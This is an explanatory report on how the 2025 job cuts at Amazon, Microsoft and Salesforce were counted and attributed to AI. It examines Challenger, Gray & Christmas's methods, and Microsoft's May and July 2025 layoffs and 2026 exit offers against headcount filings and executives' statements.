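# The 2025 job cuts at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce and how far AI explains them

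## How US job cuts are counted and when one is attributed to AI

Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce each cut thousands of office jobs in 2025. All three sell artificial intelligence, and their executives often talked that year about the work it could take over. By December, news outlets were presenting these cuts as leading examples of a wider pattern and reporting that AI was behind nearly 55,000 US job cuts in 2025.

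The job-cut figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that counts announced job cuts. Journalists supplied the names Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce; the firm's year-end report doesn't list the employers whose cuts make up the figure. Working out how much of it belongs to these three companies therefore has to start with how the firm counts.

### What goes into the count

Employers pay Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, to help the people they dismiss find new work. James Challenger founded the firm in 1966, and since 1993 it has published a regular count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. They sort the cuts by industry, place and reason. In October 2025, a heavy month with 153,074 cuts, they tracked nearly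 450 separate plans, according to the firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025).

The tally counts jobs that employers have publicly announced they plan to cut. Most of these cuts have not happened when the firm publishes the tally, as NBC News pointed out in *Layoff announcements just hit the highest level since the pandemic*. CME Group, the futures exchange operator, tells users of its economic calendar to treat the count with caution because it does not separate layoffs due soon from those years away, or dismissals from attrition (leaving a post empty when its holder goes). The count also includes some early-retirement offers.

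In November 2026, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The *Challenger Report* for that month (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012. It also lists 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its head office, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The report appears to count several years of planned reductions in a single month.

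Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts cuts by "US-based employers", and NBC News reported that the firm includes overseas jobs when a multinational cuts them. The firm lists each plan either where the layoffs fall or at the company's headquarters, depending on which the announcement gives. So when Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, the *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month counted all 16,000, and the total for Washington state, where Amazon is based, was 19,526. A worldwide figure from Microsoft or Salesforce would presumably be counted the same way, without subtracting staff in India or Ireland. The term "US job cuts", which most headlines use, is therefore slightly imprecise.

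### How a cut gets its reason

The firm's year-end table for 2025 divides 1,206,374 job cuts among 28 headings, one of which is "No Reason Provided". The 28 figures add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one heading, even when the employer gave several reasons.

Some job cuts are easy to classify. UPS, the parcel carrier, said in January 2026 that it would cut 30,000 jobs after severing ties with Amazon. The "Contract Loss" heading totalled 30,784 that month, so the firm almost certainly counted all the UPS cuts there. Other cuts, such as Amazon's in January, require judgement. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed that cut mainly to over-hiring and surplus layers of management, although Amazon's chief executive had said that AI would lead to job losses in the coming years. Neither report includes a rule for choosing between reasons when an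 employer gives several.

The researchers rely on the employer's own account. Human Resources Director wrote in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn't buying it* (2026) that the count "is not an independent measure of what drove each cut". An AI-attributed cut is an announced cut that the firm files under "Artificial Intelligence". If a company automates a department and calls it restructuring, the jobs go under "Restructuring".

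These are the main lines for 2025, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), with the shares worked out from its totals:

| Reason in the firm's table | Announced cuts, 2025 | Share of all cuts |
|---|---:|---:|
| DOGE Actions | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-Cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
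| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| No Reason Provided | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| The 20 other reasons together | 155,959 | 12.9% |
| Total | 1,206,374 | 100% |

DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and its line covers federal employees and contractors. Its cuts were so large that they lower every other category's share of the total. Without them, AI accounts for 6.0% of cuts, still well behind restructuring and cost-cutting, which are vague categories that could include almost any job cut.

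The firm has tracked AI as a reason only since 2023. By the end of 2025 it had recorded 71,825 cuts under that reason, more than three-quarters of them in 2025. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that the firm counted 142,393 such cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The share rose partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025.

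### The heading next door

The "Technological Update" category in the table is hard to interpret because it covers automation and new software, and the firm itself adds the words "possibly AI". By mid-2025 the firm had attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, but employers had explicitly blamed AI for only 75 of them. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that companies were using the phrase "technological update" more than at any time in the past decade. He suspected that some employers were using it for AI cuts because they "don't want press on it".

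Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists 20,219 job cuts under Technological Update through the end of September. That total was unchanged at the end of December. The firm added no cuts to the category in the last three months of the year, while AI-attributed cuts more than tripled.

This has at least two possible explanations. Employers may have become more willing to mention AI in the autumn, so that plans they would have called a technology update in May became AI plans in October. Or the researchers may have changed how they sorted ambiguous wording. The published totals fit either explanation, and in both cases some of the growth in the AI figure could come from relabeling. Together, the two headings account for 75,055 cuts, or 6.2% of the year's total. That is a reasonable upper figure for cuts that employers openly tied to AI or something like it,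 but AI may have affected more jobs than that, because companies can choose not to mention it.

### Where the three names came from

Challenger, Gray & Christmas named no employer at all in the year-end report, under AI or any other reason. The link to Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce comes from press coverage, chiefly an article that CNBC published on 21 December 2025. Other outlets made similar pairings, and their line-ups differ:

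- Gizmodo, in *AI Gets the Blame for 55,000 Layoffs in 2025*, discussed Amazon and Salesforce beside the figure, and doubted that AI was the real cause of most such cuts.
- CRN, a trade magazine, in *The 10 Biggest Tech Company Layoffs Of 2025*, named Amazon, Salesforce and IBM as companies that had cited AI.
- IBTimes UK, in *Did AI Take Over 50000 Jobs in 2025?*, had all four, and wrote that they "reportedly appear on this list".

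That last phrase changed what the pairing implied. Reporters had set a total from one source beside company statements from other sources, which is a fair way to illustrate a statistic. A reader of the IBTimes UK version would think that the firm keeps a public list of AI layoffs with Amazon on it. Some of the three companies' cuts may well be in the 54,836. The month-by-month figures allow a partial check, covered later, but any result is an inference.

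The reported number of AI-attributed cuts also varies slightly between news stories, mostly because of timing. Stories from December 2025 used the November report, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas published as a *Challenger Report* (2025) on 4 December. December added another 142 AI-attributed cuts, bringing the year's total to 54,836, so the total through November was 54,694. Another figure in circulation, 54,883, is 47 above the year-end total and 189 above the November one. A later revision or a copying error could explain this difference, which is too small to matter.

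Other errors were larger. Gizmodo put AI's share at "less than 1%" of job losses, when the figures in its own article give about 5%. NewsNation, in *Layoff announcements top 1.1 million, most since 2020 pandemic*, repeated the firm's own mistaken figure that cuts through November were up 54% on the same months of 2024. The firm had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve of 2024, and in January it corrected the rise to 62%.

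### Other ways to count the same cuts

A company's announcement, its legal filings and its annual headcount can give three different numbers for one round of layoffs, all of them correct.

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give notice, normally 60 days, before a mass layoff or the closing of a site. The legal filing, called a WARN notice, usually gives the site and the number of jobs. State labour departments publish the notices, each in its own format, and trackers such as layofftracker.us collect them. For a company like Microsoft, the notices are firmer evidence than a press statement because they link job cuts to a place and a date. But they cover only US sites, and small groups of dismissals can fall below the legal threshold, so a WARN total will usually be lower than the worldwide figure the company announced.

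A gross cut is the number of jobs an employer removes, while the net change in headcount also takes into account the people it hires. If an employee whose job is cut moves to another job at the same company, known as redeployment, the lost job is part of the gross cut but the move doesn't reduce headcount.

Suppose a company with 10,000 staff announces 1,000 job cuts, 400 of them at large US sites. It finds other jobs at the company for 150 of the people affected and hires 700 new people over the same year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas would record 1,000 cuts, while WARN notices would cover about 400. In total, 850 people would leave, and the company would end the year with 9,850 staff, a net fall of 150. A journalist could accurately report this as a job cut of a tenth of the workforce or as almost no change in headcount.

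The difference between gross and net job cuts matters when judging AI's role. If a company dismisses 1,000 support agents and hires 1,000 salespeople, AI may have replaced the agents even though total headcount is unchanged. If it instead dismisses 1,000 programmers and hires 1,000 cheaper ones elsewhere, the gross cut is the same size, but AI may have played no part. The firm's tally counts only gross cuts. The firm also publishes hiring plans, which totaled 507,647 for 2025, but nearly three-quarters of these were for seasonal work, so subtracting one total from the other would not give a useful net figure.

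### Four ways a cut can be linked to AI

Even when an employer sincerely cites AI as the reason for job cuts, it can mean quite different decisions. Four of them recur in the 2025 statements. The examples here are invented.

- Replacement: AI already does the work. A travel agency's chatbot handles most booking changes, so the agency closes half of its call desk.
- Anticipation: the employer expects AI to do the work. A bank lets 200 analysts go because it hopes that new software will draft their reports next year.
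- Funding: the savings pay for AI. A software company dismisses part of its sales force to help cover the cost of data centres.
- Reorganisation: the company wants fewer layers so as to move faster in an AI market. A phone maker removes a third of its middle managers so that product teams can decide things in days.

Most people who read that AI took 55,000 jobs think of replacement. It is also the easiest of the four to test, because if AI has replaced workers, there should be an identifiable system in use and the work should still be getting done.

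In a press release, job cuts made because an employer expects AI to do the work can sound almost the same as cuts made because AI already does it. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that readers should look past the headline to the employer's own wording, which tends to be "We expect that AI will cover this work." Such forecasts can be wrong. The payments company Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts in 2025 after concluding that they had gone too far, as CFO Dive noted, citing Bloomberg.

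When a company cuts jobs to fund AI, the AI need not do any of the departed employees' work, now or later. The same people might have lost their jobs if the company had wanted the money for a different investment. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described Amazon as one of the large companies redirecting money to investments such as AI. The link to AI is looser still when a company cuts jobs to reorganise. Companies were cutting managers long before chatbots, and the AI market may be the cause of the latest round or just the newest argument for it.

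The firm's table does not separate these types of cut. It lists both replacement cuts and anticipation cuts under "Artificial Intelligence" if the employer mentions AI. It could as easily list a funding cut under "Cost-Cutting" and a reorganisation under "Restructuring", depending on how the company worded its announcement. The AI heading can also include cuts that companies made for other reasons but attributed to AI, a practice called AI washing. Andy Challenger's remarks suggest that employers have reasons both to mention AI and to avoid mentioning it. In mid-2025 he thought that some were avoiding the word for fear of bad press, but by February 2026 he said that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it".

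## Microsoft, May and June 2025: about 6,000 jobs and a drive to remove managers

On 13 May 2025, Microsoft began telling about 6,000 employees that they would lose their jobs. This was its largest round of layoffs since it cut 10,000 jobs in 2023, according to Axios (2025). The company said it wanted fewer managers and did not mention AI. Many observers still suspected AI, partly because so many of those laid off wrote software, and partly because of a remark chief executive Satya Nadella had made two weeks earlier.

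### The announcement and the smaller round in June

Microsoft said the cuts would affect just under 3% of its staff but gave no exact total. Its last published headcount was 228,000 full-time employees in June 2024, about 55% of them in the United States, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft to lay off about 3% of its workforce* (2025). Three percent of that is 6,840 people, and Entrepreneur wrote that more than 6,600 could lose their jobs. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, estimated about 6,000 after accounting for people Microsoft had already dismissed that year for poor performance. Most outlets used that figure, which is 2.6% of 228,000.

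The May cuts were separate from Microsoft's performance dismissals. Business Insider had reported in January that the company was about to dismiss "underperforming employees". A company may well replace someone it dismisses for poor work, but in May Microsoft was removing the jobs themselves. PYMNTS's *Microsoft to Cut 3% of Workforce While Reducing Management Layers* noted that a spokesperson told CNBC the cuts had nothing to do with performance.

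Microsoft's official statement described the layoffs as changes to "best position the company for success in a dynamic marketplace". KSL's *Microsoft lays off about 3% of its workforce* reports that Microsoft also said the cuts would reach all levels, teams and regions but focus on reducing the number of managers. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had told investors on 30 April that the company was "increasing our agility by reducing layers with fewer managers", according to Microsoft's transcript of its earnings call. Layers are the levels of managers between the chief executive and the staff who manage no one. Hood was explaining why Microsoft's operating margin had risen to 46%, so she was presenting the policy as a way to hold down costs as well as to speed up decisions.

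On 2 June, Microsoft filed notice of 305 more job cuts in Washington state, effective 1 August, according to Layoff Tracker. Windows Central's *Microsoft lays off another 305 employees, this time closer to home* shows that the company explained these cuts in almost the same words as in May. The two rounds total about 6,300 jobs. A larger round of about 9,000 followed in July.

### Which jobs went in Washington state

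The best evidence on who lost their jobs is the WARN notice Microsoft filed in Washington, its home state. It covered 1,985 jobs, 1,510 in Microsoft offices and 475 remote. The cuts took effect on 12 July, 60 days after the announcement. They made up about a third of the worldwide total and equalled roughly 3.7% of the 54,000 people Microsoft employed in the Seattle region, so the company cut a larger share of its staff there than elsewhere.

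Bloomberg reporters Ford and Day (2025) went through the state documents job by job in *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise*. Software engineers were by far the largest group, at more than 40%. TechRadar's *Programmers bore the brunt of Microsoft’s layoffs in its home state* gives the number as 817, which works out at 41%. Product managers and technical program managers accounted for almost 600 more, or about 30%. Few people in sales or marketing lost their jobs. About 17% of those dismissed, or roughly 340 people, were managers.

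The reported finding that engineers were the largest group and managers a minority is therefore correct. But managers are a minority in any company, so this doesn't by itself contradict Microsoft's explanation. Ford and Day compared managers' share of the cuts with their normal share of the staff. Managers were also about 17% of Microsoft's workforce at the end of 2023, according to a report the company filed with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. At that ratio, cutting managers and other employees in the same proportion still leaves each manager with about five people to manage. A drive to remove layers of management should have raised that number.

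Microsoft may have cut more managers outside Washington. If managers made up 30% of all 6,000 cuts, that would be 1,800 people. Only about 340 of them were in Washington, so the other 1,460 would have to make up 36% of the 4,015 cuts elsewhere. That is possible, but no published data show it.

Job titles also complicate the test. A product manager decides what a piece of software should do, and a technical program manager keeps a project on schedule. Many of them supervise nobody, so they may not count as managers in the notices. A company that wanted fewer people coordinating the work of others might still cut them. If they are included, Microsoft's explanation fits perhaps another 30% of the Washington cuts, but it still doesn't account for the 817 engineers. Microsoft could also have removed a layer of management by moving managers into jobs without staff, which would not appear in a layoff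 notice. Removing managers was probably one aim of the round, but it is a poor description of who lost their jobs.

The 41% figure also can't show whether the cuts fell disproportionately on engineers unless we know what share of Microsoft's Washington staff were engineers. Microsoft develops much of its software around its headquarters in Redmond, so any large layoff there would include many engineers.

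Microsoft's annual filing gives worldwide figures, which GeekWire (2025) compared with those of the year before:

| Type of work | Staff, 30 June 2025 | Change over the year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operations | 89,000 | +3,000 |
| Product research and development | 80,000 | −1,000 |
| Sales and marketing | 44,000 | −1,000 |
| General and administration | 15,000 | −1,000 |
| Total | 228,000 | 0 |

Research and development, the category that includes most software engineers, shrank by about 1%, sales and marketing by about 2%, and administration by about 6%. These are net changes, and they suggest that Microsoft was hiring developers while it dismissed others. The figures are rough because Microsoft rounds to the nearest thousand. GeekWire took them to include the May layoffs, but the Washington cuts took effect twelve days after the count, so some of the workers laid off there may still have been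 on the payroll.

### What Nadella said about AI-written code

Nadella made his remark on 29 April at LlamaCon, Meta's conference for AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked him on stage how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. Nadella put it at "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" (GeekWire, 2025). Repos, or repositories, are where programmers store a project's code.

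Sources differ on the rest of the sentence. GeekWire quotes Nadella as continuing with "and some of our projects", which would mean that AI had written certain projects entirely. A transcript of the video clip in The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025) has "in some of our projects", which would limit the 20% to 30% to those projects. APH Networks' *Microsoft CEO claims 30% of its new code is written by AI* has "and in". Bloomberg took the narrower meaning and reported that AI wrote as much as 30% of the code in some projects. Other outlets applied the figure to Microsoft as a whole, and Techzine's *AI writes 30-40% of Microsoft code* gave a higher one.

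Nadella was probably talking about recent code when he said "inside of our repos". Taken literally, the phrase would include decades of old Windows and Office code, and AI tools that were only a few years old can't have written 30% of that. According to PC Gamer, he said that AI was mostly writing new code rather than reworking existing code. *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he also said AI did better in Python than in C++, a programming language that Microsoft's older products rely on heavily.

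It is also unclear what Nadella counted as written by AI. A programmer may type half a line and accept a suggested ending, or describe a whole feature and let an AI agent build it. Techzine pointed out that without this distinction nobody outside Microsoft knows what the percentage means. Nadella didn't explain how the company had measured it, and he may have been estimating, since he used "maybe" and "probably" in the same sentence. He also runs a company that sells AI coding tools.

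Neither chief executive discussed what this meant for engineers' jobs. Two weeks later Microsoft dismissed hundreds of engineers, which made it easy to connect the cuts to AI. Bloomberg began its article on the Washington notices by saying that even software developers were at risk in the age of AI, and it repeated Nadella's figure. In July, Fortune (2025) contrasted the number of engineers cut in May with the company's repeated statements about management layers.

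Microsoft at first did not say whether AI tools had played any part in the cuts. It later said that productivity gains from AI were not a primary factor, though they could still have been a secondary one. Challenger, Gray & Christmas can't have attributed the May round to AI, since it had recorded only 75 AI-attributed cuts by the middle of the year.

The cost of AI may also have contributed to the layoffs. Microsoft's capital spending, mainly on data centres and the equipment in them, was $21.4 billion in the first three months of 2025, and Hood told investors that building AI infrastructure was reducing the profit margin on cloud services. Executives had promised to hold down other spending. The layoffs could pay for only a small part of the data centres and would do more to protect the profit margin. If each of the 6,000 jobs cost $250,000 a year, an assumed figure, the annual saving would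 be $1.5 billion, or 7% of that one quarter's capital spending.

### Why 30% of the code is not 30% of the engineers

Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so even if AI did write 30% of a team's code, the team would not necessarily need 30% fewer engineers.

A hypothetical team of ten engineers works 400 hours a week, or 40 hours each. They spend 120 of those hours writing code and the other 280 deciding what to build, reading existing code, testing, reviewing each other's work and attending meetings. If an AI tool starts writing 30% of the code, and every line takes the same effort, it saves 36 hours. The engineers spend 12 hours checking and correcting its work, so the net saving is 24 hours. That is 6% of the team's time, or about 0.6 of an engineer, rather than the three engineers that 30% might suggest.

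Different assumptions change the result. If the engineers spent 60% of their time writing code and never had to check the tool's work, they would save 18%. They would save less than in the first case if the tool wrote mainly the easy lines. If they write 700 lines by hand, as before, and the tool adds 300 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share of the code is 30% but the engineers save no time. AI's share can also understate the saving, because a tool that finds the cause of a fault may save a day's work while writing only one line.

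Even a real time saving doesn't have to lead to layoffs. The team that saves 6% of its time can do about 6% more work with the same ten people. Whether the company does that or employs fewer engineers depends on how much more software it wants.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that AI saved a lot of time on some tasks but little overall. A programmer told Michigan Public (2025) that a rough prototype now took him five minutes instead of an hour, and that mistakes in it hardly mattered. The same report cited a Danish study that found a gain of about 3%, which co-author Anders Humlum called "modest relative to the experiments". At Microsoft, 30% of the 80,000 people in product research and development would be 24,000, whereas the net fall in the year to June 2025 was about 1,000.

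AI's share of code has since risen sharply at some companies. By January 2026, Anthropic put its own share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's headcount fell by 5,000 to 223,000 in the year to June 2026, its first annual fall since 2016, while revenue rose 18%, GeekWire reported. Research and development jobs declined for a second year.

That makes it more plausible that AI is now reducing Microsoft's need for developers, but it is little evidence about May 2025, when the tools were much weaker. In November 2026 Nadella recalled that Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, began as a code-completion tool, and that Anthropic's Claude Code, which arrived in 2025, then changed how programmers worked within about six months. In *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, Constantin (2026) reported that Nadella also discussed a slowdown in junior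 hiring and the company's offers to pay staff who chose to leave. Nadella didn't answer when asked whether those offers were a prelude to layoffs.

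## Microsoft, July 2025: about 9,000 jobs during record profits

On 2 July 2025, seven weeks after the May layoffs began, Microsoft started a larger round. It published no total and would say only that the cuts came to about 4% of its workforce a year earlier, Fortune reported. Four percent of 228,000 employees is 9,120, and most outlets wrote "about 9,000". With the roughly 6,300 jobs cut in May and June, that made more than 15,000 for the year, or almost 7% of the staff.

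Microsoft's net income in the most recent quarter was $25.8 billion, 18% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Three weeks after the layoff announcement, Satya Nadella wrote to employees to explain why the company was laying people off while doing so well.

### The announcement and the divisions affected

In its official statement, Microsoft said it was making organisational changes for a "dynamic marketplace", nearly the same wording it used in May. It also said it needed fewer managers and wanted to streamline its products, procedures and roles, but it did not mention AI.

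The cuts fell on sales and other customer-facing jobs, on the Xbox video game business, and on teams in several countries. Phil Spencer, then the head of Xbox, told his staff that the division would follow the rest of Microsoft in "removing layers of management to increase agility and effectiveness". In the same memo, he said Xbox would also "end or decrease work in certain areas of the business", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft cuts 9,000 jobs in latest round of layoffs* (2025). A company that stops making a game no longer needs the people making it, regardless of AI or the number of managers, and this probably explains some of the Xbox cuts.

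Much less is known about who lost their jobs in July than in May. Microsoft's July notice to Washington state covered 830 workers tied to its Redmond headquarters, about 9% of the round, while the May notice covered about a third. The lower share would make sense if Microsoft cut many salespeople, who tend to work near their customers.

### Nadella's memo of 24 July

Microsoft published the full memo on its corporate blog. In *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, Nadella (2025) began with the layoffs, which he said had been "weighing heavily" on him. He thanked those who had left and acknowledged the "seeming incongruence of the times we're in". Microsoft had laid people off, he wrote, even though it was thriving by every objective measure, its capital spending was higher than ever before, and "our overall headcount is relatively unchanged".

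He called this "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value". By franchise value he seems to have meant a lasting advantage from products and customers a company already has. If software companies have no such advantage, Microsoft can't tell much from this year's profits about whether it has the right staff for the next product. That is an argument for changing the workforce in good years as well as bad, but it doesn't explain why these 15,000 jobs had to go, or why Microsoft couldn't retrain more of the people who held them.

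Nadella then asked employees to accept a process of "unlearning" and "learning". He said Microsoft had to keep its existing business growing while creating new product categories, with new business models and "a new production function". In economics, a production function describes how a company turns inputs, such as labour and machinery, into output. A new one could mean more computing power and fewer people for the same amount of software. This is the closest he came to saying that AI would change how many employees Microsoft needs.

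Most of the memo is about the company's change of direction. Nadella wrote that Bill Gates's idea of Microsoft as a "software factory" was no longer enough. Microsoft would become an "intelligence engine" that let customers build their own tools, and he pictured all 8 billion people on Earth being able to call up a researcher, an analyst or a coding agent. His three business priorities were security, quality and AI transformation. The last meant rebuilding every level of Microsoft's technology for AI, from data centres to applications.

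He connected this to the way people worked, writing that AI was changing "how we are structured", that teams were reorganising and that the scope of jobs was growing. He wrote that this might feel messy and compared it with the early 1990s, when PCs and office software were spreading to every desk.

Of the four links between AI and job cuts, Nadella's memo best fits reorganisation, because he presented AI as a market that Microsoft has to reshape itself to win. He did not write that AI was doing the work of anyone who had been laid off, or repeat the company's explanation of three weeks earlier, that it wanted fewer managers. He mentioned record capital spending a few lines before the layoffs but did not say that the layoffs paid for it.

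### How 15,000 cuts left headcount flat

Microsoft reports its full-time staff once a year, as of 30 June. The 2026 figures below come from its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. The 2025 column repeats the figures given for the May round, and the 2024 column is calculated from the changes listed there.

| Type of work | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
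| Operations | 86,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 |
| Product research and development | 81,000 | 80,000 | 77,000 |
| Sales and marketing | 45,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| General and administration | 16,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 |

Nadella's claim was therefore correct on the latest official count. However, that count was taken in June 2025, two days before Microsoft announced the July round, so its flat total does not reflect the July cuts. The Washington jobs cut in May also did not end until 12 July. Many of the 9,000 were probably still on the payroll, serving out their notice, even when Nadella wrote his memo.

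The count a year later, which includes the July cuts, was down by 5,000, or 2.2%. That is a third of the 15,000 jobs cut, and hiring explains most of the difference. At the time of the memo, Entrepreneur attributed the stable headcount to Microsoft's continued recruitment.

A large company has to hire thousands of people a year to stay the same size. Suppose that 8% of Microsoft's staff, or about 18,000 people, resign or retire in a year (the rate is invented). If the company also cuts 15,000 jobs, it can hire 33,000 people and finish the year with the same headcount.

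The 9,000 July jobs, and the 2,290 Washington jobs from the May and June cuts, all ended after the June 2025 headcount. If everyone affected had left, layoffs alone would have reduced headcount by about 11,300 over the following year, but it fell by 5,000. Microsoft must have made up the other 6,300, roughly, by hiring more people than resigned or retired, or by finding new jobs for some of those whose jobs it had cut. In July 2026 the company said it had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, though not all of them had necessarily been facing dismissal.

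The make-up of the workforce changed more than its size. Over two years Microsoft added 3,000 people in operations, which includes data centres, product support and consulting, and lost 8,000 elsewhere. Half of those losses were in research and development, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rose 18% as Fiscal 2026 Workforce Fell by 5,000* (2026) noted was about 4,000 below its 2024 peak. Some of that drop may reflect Xbox's project cuts rather than AI coding tools, since game developers presumably belong to the same category.

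Most of the decline was in the United States. Microsoft had 125,000 US employees in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), and 121,000 a year later. Its staff abroad fell by about 1,000, to 102,000.

### What Althoff and Smith said about AI

A week after the July announcement, the press reported that one senior executive had told employees how much money AI was saving. On the same day, it reported another senior executive's statement to journalists that AI savings had not been the main reason for the layoffs.

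Judson Althoff, then chief commercial officer and in charge of sales, told staff that AI had saved Microsoft more than $500 million the previous year in its call centres alone and had made employees and customers more satisfied. He also described gains in sales and software engineering, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025), which relied on one person familiar with an internal presentation. Althoff said Microsoft had also begun using AI to deal with smaller customers. The extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million in AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) reports him saying that this effort was new but already generating tens of millions of dollars.

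The $500 million call-centre saving is the best evidence Microsoft executives gave that summer that AI was replacing workers, because it concerns a specific kind of work and the company had already made the saving. Assuming a call-centre worker costs $50,000 a year, $500 million would pay for 10,000 workers for a year.

But the saving doesn't show up as a fall in Microsoft's own staff. Product support belongs to operations, the one group that grew in the year to June 2025. Growth in data-centre staff could have hidden a fall in support staff, or Microsoft could have saved money by handling more calls without hiring more people. Outside contractors may instead have been answering many of the calls. They are not in Microsoft's headcount, and any jobs their employers cut after losing work would not be among the 15,000. Althoff's figure could therefore be accurate even if the saving explains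 few of the layoffs.

In a memo first reported by Business Insider, he planned to shift the sales force from traditional salespeople to technical experts who could show customers how to use AI. Pragati Chougule of The Bridge Chronicle wrote that Microsoft was letting thousands of salespeople go and planned to replace many of them with people who had stronger technical skills. If so, these salespeople lost their jobs because AI changed what Microsoft was selling, and other people, rather than software, would take over the selling.

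The second executive was Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. He was in Seattle to launch a $4 billion, five-year programme to help people adapt to AI, and the first question was what he would say to former employees who blamed AI for their dismissal. GeekWire reported that he said efficiency gains from AI were "not a predominant factor" in the cuts. He pointed to shifting priorities, market conditions and the need to move resources to growing areas. On whether AI had already made the company productive enough to need fewer people, he said, "I don't think that's the story in this instance." But he expected AI to fundamentally reshape jobs at Microsoft in the long term.

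In an interview afterwards, he said that rising capital spending, an estimated $80 billion in the financial year that had just ended, had put pressure on the company to hold down its operating costs. In the technology industry, he said, those costs are "more about the number of employees than anything else".

Critics challenged both answers. Thurrott's *Yes, AI is to Blame for the Microsoft Layoffs* argued that the word "predominant" implied that AI efficiency had played some part, and that Smith's comment on capital spending admitted that AI was behind the cuts. The first point is fair, though it rests on one word in a spoken answer. The second confuses two claims. Smith had denied that AI was doing the work of the people laid off, but conceded that the cost of building AI gave Microsoft a reason to employ fewer people. Someone laid off to help pay for AI can fairly blame it, but the layoff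 is not evidence of what AI can do.

Both men also had reasons for their emphasis. Althoff ran sales at a company that sells AI for call centres, and being able to point to its own large saving helps it sell that product. Smith was launching a programme meant to reassure people about AI and work. Neither gave figures that would let an outsider divide the July cuts by cause.

### Retirements, layoffs and an exit offer in 2026

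Microsoft changed its approach in April 2026, when it began offering long-serving US employees money to retire voluntarily. It had never before made an offer on that scale. About 7% of its US workforce was eligible, or about 8,750 people by Bloomberg's calculation, and more than 30% of them accepted. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) put the number who accepted at around 3,000.

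Microsoft cut about 4,800 more jobs on 6 July, or 2.1% of its workforce. Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026) reported that 1,600 of those laid off worked at Xbox. Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, wrote to employees that most of the changes were in Xbox and the commercial business. The company was also transferring four game studios to new management. It had recently set up a unit, Frontier Company, to place its engineers alongside customers, which continued the change in sales approach that Althoff had begun a year before.

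This time the company addressed AI directly. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman wrote, "The roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". Unlike Smith in 2025, she left no room for AI as a lesser cause. But in the next lines she wrote that AI was changing how people worked and that some everyday tasks could now be automated. The two statements are compatible if the automated tasks were spread thinly across many jobs, or if they belonged mostly to people who stayed. Microsoft did not publish a breakdown of the 4,800 by job title, which would have helped to check this. Coleman also warned that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes.

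On 26 October, Microsoft made a much broader offer. About 60,000 employees, or 27% of the workforce, could choose to leave with a severance package. The offer covered staff in the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom, from entry level to vice president. In the United States, the package included at least eight weeks' pay, plus continued stock vesting, health care and career services, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*. Windows, Xbox, finance and human resources staff could apply, while marketing and security teams were among those left out.

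Millward estimated that 18,000 employees would accept the offer, assuming the same 30% rate as for the retirement programme. Microsoft expected less than 5%, or fewer than 3,000 people. Microsoft's figure is more plausible because the retirement programme was for long-serving staff, many of whom may have been close to leaving anyway. Herrera reported that, according to a spokesperson, 3% to 5% of employees had accepted similar offers at other large technology companies.

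Coleman did not mention AI in her post about the exit offer. Analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, attributed the offer to Microsoft's efforts to protect its profit margins as the cost of AI infrastructure rose. According to Millward, they also calculated that revenue per employee had risen from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in a year. The $1.1 million figure looks too low. Revenue grew 18% to $331.8 billion, so the previous year's was about $281 billion, or $1.23 million for each of 228,000 employees. Revenue per employee therefore rose by about a fifth, mostly because revenue grew rather than because headcount fell. This increase does not show that AI made staff more productive, since a company can raise its revenue by renting out more data-centre capacity without hiring many people.

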